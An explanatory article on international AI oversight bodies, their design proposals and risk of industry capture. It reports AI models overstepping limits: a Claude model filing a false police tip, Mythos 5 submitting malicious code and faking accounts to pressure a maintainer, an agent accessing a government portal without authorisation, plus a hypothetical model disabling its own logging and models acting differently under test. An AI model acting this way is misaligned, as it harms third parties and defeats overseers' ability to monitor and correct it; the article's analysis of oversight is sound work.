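# Multinational AI alignment consortia and their evolution into corporate oversight bodies

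## What is a multinational alignment consortium, and what would it oversee?

A multinational AI alignment consortium is a joint body of several states, companies or other parties that sets, tests or enforces requirements on the alignment and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, within limits that society accepts. As of December 2026, no multinational body holds binding power over alignment, but governments, companies and researchers have proposed several, and some weaker joint bodies exist. A concern about all of them is that the companies under oversight may end up running the overseer. That would make it a corporate oversight body, which oversees companies but is founded, funded or governed by them.

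### Alignment, frontier models and evaluations

Developers train today's leading AI models on huge quantities of text and other data, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. They do not program the resulting behaviour line by line, so they learn what a model does in a given situation largely by observing it. Many models now work as agents that browse websites, run programs and fill in forms, so a misaligned model can take harmful actions as well as give bad answers.

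A small case from 2026 illustrates what a consortium might oversee. On 18 July Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not thought to rule out forms. The tip ended up as spam and no investigator received it, so the harm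 was slight, but the model had literally followed most of its instructions and still done something that no one involved wanted.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly, as a highly capable foundation model (one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first rough way to identify such models, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise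 for regulators. An overseer needs a more exact definition because the definition determines which companies it oversees.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All three have blind spots. For example, a model may treat a real situation as a test, or behave differently when it recognises a test.

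The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in July 2026. During one of its cybersecurity evaluations, a more capable Anthropic model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm followed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then reran the episode in simulated copies (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in set-ups where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

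In its own assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after its researchers edited the transcript to make the situation look less like a simulation. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to conduct a cyberattack. It may be right, but this reassuring interpretation comes from the company that sells the model, which is the basic reason for having someone else examine the evidence too.

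### Why oversight across borders

A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build frontier models, but people almost everywhere use them or are affected by them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia announced mandatory obligations for frontier companies on 10 November. Legislation expected in early 2027 would create a safety regulator and require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations, but the penalties have not been decided.

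Such a law can regulate what a foreign company sells in Australia, but it has much less power to control how that company trains a model in California or to find out what its staff saw in internal tests. And if dozens of countries each build a separate regime, most will probably struggle to hire people who can examine a frontier model. Pooling the work is the obvious solution, if the countries where the developers are based agree to it.

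The other reason is fear that a company or state that slows down alone to do more safety work may lose its lead to a rival. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. By that measure, a leading developer that paused alone for half a year could lose most or all of its advantage over open-weight models. The gap may be wider in other fields.

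Parties have more reason to show restraint when a rule binds everyone, provided each can check that the rest are complying. This may be why offers of restraint tend to come with requests for common rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down and called for national and international standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

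### The five tasks of oversight

Anderljung and colleagues divided the regulation of frontier AI into standards, visibility for the regulator, and compliance. Oversight can be divided more finely into setting a standard, gaining access, testing, publishing, and imposing a consequence. This division is more useful for tracing who controls an overseer, because a company can take over one task and leave the rest in public hands.

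In a hypothetical case, a company has finished a model called Kestrel and plans to release it in sixty countries next month. In the company's own trials, Kestrel has occasionally switched off the logging that records its actions. A joint body learns of the planned release, and its options depend on which of the five tasks it can carry out.

If a consortium has no written standard, its testers might reproduce a fault in 3 runs out of 1,000 and have no way to settle whether that is too many. The company could simply say the rate is low for the industry. Something close to this was happening in the United States in 2026. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". A government can stop a model this way, but the developer won't know what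 to fix, nor will the public know what it is being protected from.

To apply a standard, the body also needs model access, which is what an outside evaluator may see and do. Access ranges from querying a public product to examining a model's internals and the company's records. If the body can only query the public product, it cannot start testing until the release. The public version of Kestrel may also lack the tools and long assignments in which the fault appears, in which case the testers would find nothing and report that in good faith.

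A body that can read the company's documents but cannot test the model has a different problem. It may read in a summary that the company's engineers classified the episodes as software bugs, but it cannot tell whether they were right without running the model itself.

If the body tests Kestrel, finds the fault and keeps the finding private, the company may well promise a repair, but the sixty governments learn nothing, and neither do rival developers whose models may have the same flaw. Outsiders also can't judge whether the body was strict or lenient. Delay has a similar effect. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Some companies have begun to publish such cases themselves. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September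 2026, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to report under it.

Last, let the body do everything except impose a consequence. It publishes a damning report on Monday, and the company releases Kestrel on Tuesday.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic performed all five tasks itself. It wrote the instructions that served as the standard, had full access to its own model, ran the test and decided what to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company also chose the consequence, which was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. These decisions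 look sensible, but Anthropic made them alone, and another company could have decided otherwise.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that companies' published safety frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". Those are gaps in standards, testing and consequences. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each called for independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and for a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access. They disagree about how much power the US government should hold. It is now fairly widely agreed that these tasks need doing, and most of the argument is over who should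 do them.

### Four kinds of body

Joint bodies differ most in who founds them and who governs them afterwards.

| Kind of body | Founders | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | States, through a formal agreement | The member states |
| Network of government institutes | National testing institutes and their governments | Each government, for its own institute |
| Mixed consortium | States and companies together, sometimes with universities or charities | A board on which both hold seats |
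| Industry forum | Companies | The member companies |

A treaty body has the powers its founding agreement gives it. These can include inspection, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear material. Its weaknesses are that treaties take a long time to negotiate and that states can refuse to join.

A network of government institutes is much quicker to set up because its members already exist. AISI, a directorate of a British ministry, is one such institute. But these institutes usually test and advise without any power to regulate, and joining a network would not enable them to compel a company to give them access.

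In a mixed consortium, companies contribute models, money and expertise in return for a say in decisions. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, as Brookings described, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined heads of government for a working lunch, which had no governing power. A mixed consortium would give both sides permanent seats, and much would depend on how many seats each side had and who could outvote whom.

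The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, aims to advance safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with policymakers. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* notes that the most important condition of membership is developing and deploying frontier models, as the Forum defines them. Every company that qualifies to join such a body is therefore one that the body would have to oversee.

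Political leaders have started to ask for something stronger. On 21 September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The request is cautious, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

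For now, binding power rests with individual jurisdictions. The European Union comes closest to an exception, since its AI Act binds developers who sell in any member state, but the Act is the law of a single market, and the Union did not set up a separate joint body to check alignment. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations.

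### Three routes to company control

An overseer can become a corporate oversight body in three ways.

A consortium is captured when its decisions shift lastingly toward the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's, while its form stays the same. For example, the board that judged Kestrel would be captured if, a few years later, it had the same charter and the same public members but raised the permitted rate of logging failures whenever a big developer's model exceeded it.

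Absorption is the transfer of a public or joint body's functions, staff or ownership to companies. Intelsat, a satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964, became a private company in 2001.

Replacement happens when companies set up their own body in place of a public one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight after a plan for a federally supervised body stalled, according to Stan.

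Capture is the hardest of these to detect, because the organisation chart does not change and an observer has to compare decisions over several years. Absorption leaves a record of contracts, share sales and job moves. Replacement happens in the open but may be the hardest to judge. Where no public body exists, the founders of a company-run one can fairly say that they are filling a gap. Whether they have also prevented a better one depends on whether governments would otherwise have acted, which is usually guesswork.

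A corporate oversight body is not necessarily worse than nothing. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but judged it unlikely to be enough without government intervention, though not every co-author endorsed every claim. Self-regulation becomes a problem if it removes the pressure for governments to intervene.

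No binding multinational alignment body has ever existed, so the evidence about these routes is indirect. It comes from written proposals, weaker bodies whose advice companies can ignore, the three companies' plan, and older industries with a longer record of joint oversight. Those industries can show how control passes from the public to companies. They are less useful for judging how fast that would happen in AI, where the best model may be a few months old, and they offer little help with testing a product that can recognise when it is being tested.

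## What kinds of international body have been proposed?

Proposals for an international AI body range from a panel of scientists that writes reports to a single laboratory with a legal monopoly on building advanced AI. Stronger bodies would require states to give up more control, which is why some early proposals were modest. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an intergovernmental organisation and argued that one with binding power to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would be more effective. But AI matters for national security, so governments would be reluctant to delegate such authority, at least at first. The organisation would therefore start as a forum for policy debate and take on more regulation if support grew. Several proposals since 2023 are more ambitious, and their proponents have to explain why states and companies would accept them.

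### Four models and their precedents

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs an international body might do. Four concern the technology: supporting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI and widening access to it. The rest concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups most of these jobs into four model institutions. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was a contractor for OpenAI.

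| Model | Main work | Precedents | Part for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Building scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Possibly supplying experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Setting standards, helping countries apply them, perhaps monitoring compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); the civil aviation body ICAO | Possibly a seat, and a share in monitoring |
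| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buying or developing advanced AI and distributing it | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Partners and suppliers |
| AI Safety Project | Technical safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Lending models and staff |

The Commission could not compel anyone, so its influence would rest on its reports. Ho and colleagues doubted that it could write good ones quickly, because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, while the IPCC's assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, politics might also influence the conclusions where evidence was lacking. Ho and colleagues suggested putting a buffer between experts and policymakers and giving preference to people at the cutting edge of the technology, many of whom work for the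 companies whose products the Commission would assess.

The Governance Organization comes closest to an alignment consortium with real authority. Governments would sit on it, possibly alongside companies and civil society, and it could monitor compliance in several ways. In the least intrusive, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further and check whether each country has adopted good regulations, and some bodies of this kind also check enforcement. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, roughly as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites.

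The IAEA comparison works for computing power but much less well for alignment. An inspector can weigh uranium and count chips. A visit to a data centre may establish that a company carried out a large training run, but it cannot show whether the resulting model will switch off its own logging, as the hypothetical Kestrel did. Inspectors have to test the model to find that out, and they would probably need the company's help to test it well.

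States would also need incentives to join. Members could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. They could also reserve chips or access to models for participants.

Even with broad membership, the organisation might be too slow, because international standards take a long time to negotiate. Ho and colleagues pointed out that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They proposed working with faster expert bodies and, for urgent risks, letting a smaller group of countries go first. They also allowed for monitoring "in association with industry groups". Working with expert bodies and industry groups is practical, but the fastest expert body in AI may well be a forum of the companies themselves. If the overseer took both its technical standards and its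 monitors from industry, it would give up two of its five tasks from the start.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would instead aim to bring advanced AI to countries that cannot build it. Member states and development programmes would pool money, and the Collaborative would buy access from companies or pay them to develop suitable products. It could use safe technology as leverage by offering it only to states that accept stricter regulation. But general-purpose models can do harm as well as good, so distributing them widely may spread dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues would address this risk by keeping security tight and excluding states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways. They remained unsure whether such a body could share technology widely enough to be useful and still be safe.

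The proposal for an AI Safety Project draws on the examples of CERN and ITER, where many countries share equipment that few could afford alone. The Project would bring leading researchers together with engineers and a large amount of computing power. Unlike CERN, which has its own collider, it would depend on companies for its most important equipment, the models. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse access, since a visiting researcher might copy a model or work out how to reproduce it. The proposal therefore includes restricting membership, keeping sensitive information in separate compartments, and using older models for some research on how models work internally.

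They also worried that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where knowledge of new models is greatest. They proposed giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles. That would keep expertise in both places, but the companies whose models the Project studied would then be paying some of its staff.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, took the aviation model further. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions whose regulatory systems met international standards, leaving each country to license and supervise its own developers. To enforce these standards, they suggested that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

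Suppose a country lets its leading developer release models without testing them, and loses its certificate. Other members then stop buying the developer's models. They also stop buying the country's other goods, such as cars, if the manufacturer used those models in design work. Carmakers now have a strong reason to want their government to test models properly. The import ban could therefore create a domestic constituency for oversight that is larger and richer than the AI companies.

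States would run the organisation, and national regulators would presumably bear most of the cost of supervision. Companies would deal with their own governments, so they would have few direct ways to influence the international body. This would give it only limited protection against capture, because a developer that captured its national regulator could keep operating under a valid certificate unless the international body checked how the regulator had handled real cases.

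The import ban is also less credible against larger countries. A coalition could probably stop buying from a small state. If the United States or China lost its certificate, members would have to choose between enforcing the ban and keeping a large part of their trade, and few seem likely to enforce it. The mechanism therefore works best once the main AI powers have agreed to it.

Trager and colleagues covered only civilian AI, which leaves out systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They reasoned that civilian AI seemed to be ahead and that arms control is slow and difficult. National laws often make the same exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exclusions for defence and national security recur across its sample. A company with both commercial and military customers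 could therefore have its commercial systems certified while its military systems go unexamined.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes taking frontier AI development away from companies altogether. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually refers to AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.

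Hausenloy and colleagues argued that most oversight plans test a model after the developer has trained it, but a model might gain dangerous abilities during training. To intervene then, an overseer must watch the run continuously and be able to abort it. They concluded that this requires conducting all such runs in one controlled facility and banning them everywhere else.

The ban would be based on the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They suggested two thresholds. Runs above the lower one would need close monitoring, reports and audits from the national government, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. For the moratorium they proposed a limit of 10^24 operations. Signatory states would require cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to block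 anything larger, and would verify one another's enforcement. Over time the states would also track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) later presented MAGIC together with a global cap on computing power.

A fixed compute limit catches fewer dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged this and would lower the limit over time. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban, so the ban would probably become harder to defend politically as it became more necessary.

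States would found MAGIC by treaty and support it collectively, possibly with the United States and China as champions. Every country could join. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and would move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical advances.

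Frontier developers would lose the right to build their main product, while makers of narrow systems, such as medical imaging software, could continue as before. Cloud companies would have to help with enforcement. MAGIC's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements that carried the threat of prison, and clauses barring them from similar work after they left. Those clauses are meant for security, but they would also remove a common source of company influence, the prospect of a later job with a frontier developer.

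The obvious objection is that no government with a leading AI industry would agree. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set political feasibility aside, although they sketched a path in which the United States and a few other countries impose national bans and later turn them into a treaty. They compared this with the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The comparison is imperfect because the world could replace those chemicals with safer ones, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that there was little empirical evidence for their safer kinds of AI, so states would be giving up a working technology for an unproven one.

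### A project led by democracies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes a more politically cautious version in its work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation, and would start with nine founding members. These are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Other countries, including China, could join later.

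Members would invest in the project and receive shares of its profit. They would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023. Non-members that respected the limit would receive a share of equity, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

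Companies would keep a much bigger role than in MAGIC. The project would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

Votes would be allocated in proportion to investment, so the balance of power depends on how the members' shares add up. In a simpler body with four members holding 40, 25, 20 and 15 of 100 votes, for example, a motion that requires two-thirds of the votes would need at least 67.

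| Members voting against | Votes left in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Fails |
| 25 and 20 | 55 | Fails |
| 25 and 15 | 60 | Fails |
| 20 and 15 | 65 | Fails |
| 25 | 75 | Passes |
| 20 | 80 | Passes |
| 15 | 85 | Passes |

The largest member can block any motion alone, and any two of the others can block one together. A motion therefore needs support from the largest member and at least two others to pass. The member with 15 votes has as much influence as the one with 25, since either can provide some of that support.

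The largest member's veto makes the body more cautious if releasing a model requires a two-thirds vote, because that member can then block any release. If a two-thirds vote is instead needed to halt a release, the same member can protect one, and a developer based in its territory would need to persuade only that government to prevent the body from intervening.

In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which contractor to choose, what limits to set on the AI's values, and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

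The requirement for six founders is the more important restraint on the United States, because any four of the others could block a major decision, however few shares they held. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Shares bought by companies could then matter a great deal, even though companies cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the votes attached to those shares lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to take every decision alone.

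The major decisions also include whether to pass the project's intellectual property, and the ability to commercialise it, to a private company. A two-thirds vote could therefore begin the kind of absorption that Intelsat went through.

Forethought argues that the United States has reason to accept partners even though its companies already lead, because partners would share the cost, secure the supply of chips and help recruit talent. It estimates that, if trends continue, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. The United States would give up little, because it would still control most decisions. That control makes the plan easier to imagine than MAGIC, but weaker as international oversight.

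### Is a monopoly safer than the firms it replaces?

MAGIC and Forethought's project would both put the most powerful AI in one organisation, which could then stop development without a rival overtaking it. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be very valuable once AI starts to speed up its own development.

But a monopoly developer could abuse its position or make a serious mistake that no competitor could notice. Secrecy makes both harder to detect. MAGIC would set its own standards, test its own models and vet what its scientists publish. Anthropic did something close to this alone in the Philadelphia case, but MAGIC would have far more capable systems, and staff who talked would face the threat of prison. Hausenloy and colleagues mentioned a monitoring agency and said that a separate auditing mechanism could complement MAGIC. If MAGIC were built, that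 auditor would probably matter more than most of the features they described in detail.

Forethought's note lists concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage compared with well-regulated private development, and as one of the main reasons for hesitation. It responds that the members would watch each other. Each democracy would fear losing out to the rest and would demand checks, and the leaders of several democracies are unlikely to want authoritarian rule at the same time. As physical safeguards, half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and split them among the founders if this is technically feasible. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

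These checks work well against a government that tries to seize the project, but they do less about the contractor. A kill switch helps only if its holder knows when to use it, and the founders' leaders would learn about a misaligned model mainly from the company building it. Unless the project also employed its own testers, with full access and a separate budget, it would have replaced several private developers with a single one backed by a very large public investment. The case for a monopoly is strongest if a race between companies is likely to end in disaster and no weaker agreement can slow it, and people who doubt either claim have little reason to accept the risk.

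### What governments asked for in 2026

None of the 2026 government initiatives came close to these designs. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models stayed open to new signatories after 21 September, and more than thirty countries had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). Early support was broad but left out most of the leading AI powers. On 22 September, the signatories did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

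The Call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The institution that UN members might explore would "enable verification", which could mean anything from collecting companies' reports to sending inspectors. The Call contains no penalty for a company that refuses a test or a state that shields such a company.

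Sam Altman made his offer of restraint when the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. On 9 November, company leaders and heads of government signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of discussions hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France.

The list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations or their representatives. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign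 Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The Paris Call is more detailed than the September text and in some places goes further. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone supports rapid alerts about serious incidents.

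The wording is weaker on outside testing. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could refuse almost any test and argue that it had kept its word. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed both this text and September's, in which testing was mandatory. The companies' participation is a plausible reason for the change, but the two documents had different hosts and purposes, so the comparison does not prove it.

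Versions of the declaration differ on whether "verification" belongs in the list of areas where results are urgent. In the Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version ends the list with risk management. The word "verification" may be left over from an earlier draft.

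The Paris Call has no sanctions of its own. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Any punishment therefore depends on national law, and the commitment adds little where that law is weak. The text mentions "clear incentives" for safety but no penalty for breaking a commitment, and it goes only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

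On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could reach the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20. Getting both to agree may well require wording as loose as that of the Paris Call.

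### A network of evaluators instead of one overseer

Komaitis welcomed the Call's demands for testing and common standards but questioned its idea of a new global institution. He saw a more basic problem: very few public bodies can examine frontier AI independently, while a handful of companies control much of the computing power, money, expertise and access. Governments may end up relying on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. He argued that a new institution would not change that, and proposed building expertise from the bottom up in many places and connecting it.

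His example is the internet, which has no single governing institution. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards that let networks work together, and regional registries coordinate numerical addresses in their parts of the world. An AI equivalent would consist of many centres of expertise that share methods and can challenge governments and companies.

Countries could start a network immediately, without a treaty and without waiting for the United States or China. A network is also harder to capture than a single office, because if one evaluator grew too friendly with a developer, another could repeat the test and publish a different result.

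However, the internet comparison fails because the incentives differ. A network operator that ignores the common standards cannot connect properly to everyone else, so operators mostly comply without being forced to. An AI model works just as well if it fails a safety evaluation or never has one. An authority therefore has to require the evaluation and act on the result, and most existing testing institutes cannot do either.

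A network also has to settle disagreements. Imagine that evaluators in Norway and Singapore both examine Kestrel before its release in sixty countries. The Norwegians find the logging fault because they have access to the company's internal tools, while the Singaporeans can test only the public version and find nothing. Both report honestly, but the company quotes only the Singaporean result in its announcement and offers the Norwegians less access next time. To prevent this, the members could agree that any access given to one evaluator must be given to all, but they would need a way to make the company comply.

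## Which joint bodies exist, and what can they require of a company?

As of late 2026, no joint body can order a company to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. These bodies write guidance, pay for research, pass warnings between firms or test models with the companies' consent. Governments run some of them and companies run others. The government-run bodies have changed their names and aims several times since 2023.

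### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a multinational testing body. It links the testing institutes, or equivalent offices, of the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Each government funds and directs its own institute, and the United Kingdom coordinates the group.

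The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and dropped "safety" from the name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", which is too general to explain it. The US government may have pressed for the change, since the American institute had dropped the word from its name six months earlier, but the announcement does not show who proposed it.

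Testing had a larger place in the original plans, and the founding mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, listed it as one of four priorities. Between November 2024 and July 2025 members ran three joint exercises, in which several institutes ran similar tests on the same models and compared results. The models were already on the market, so the institutes were mostly checking their own methods. Separately, the British and American institutes worked together in late 2024 to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which is probably the closest governments have come to a joint pre-release check.

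Guidance has since become the network's main product. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first best-practice document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on defining a test's purpose, choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, and making results comparable.

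Comparable tests help institutes explain why their results differ. Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes both test the hypothetical Kestrel for its logging fault. Canada sees the fault in 3 of 1,000 runs and Japan sees it in none. If both follow common rules on settings and scoring, they can work out that Japan gave the model shorter assignments. Common rules don't fix unequal access, though, which was the problem in the Norway and Singapore example.

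The institutes may have moved from joint tests to guidance for political reasons, since a shared verdict on an American company's model would be awkward for the US government. They may also have decided that they needed common methods before a shared verdict would mean much. The public evidence fits either explanation.

One member of the network, the EU's AI Office, has legal power. Unlike the British, American and Japanese institutes, it regulates the whole AI market in its territory (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Its authority comes from EU law, and other members do not gain it by belonging to the network.

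### Britain's institute moves from safety to security

The British institute began as a government taskforce on advanced models, which ministers announced in April 2023 with about £100 million and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. It is part of a ministry, so it answers to a minister and has no board on which companies could hold seats. Araujo and colleagues described the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes as research, standards and cooperation, with safety evaluations at the centre. They also reported a criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality.

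On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a partnership with Anthropic that day. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit.

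Given the timing, Britain may have wanted to move closer to the new Trump administration, to make itself more attractive to AI companies, or both. But ministers made the decision, and the public record does not show that a company asked for it.

The institute kept working on alignment after it changed its name. Its researchers spent part of 2026 working out why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The change matters more for people worried about discrimination, which the institute's programme now mostly leaves out.

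### The American institute gets two new names

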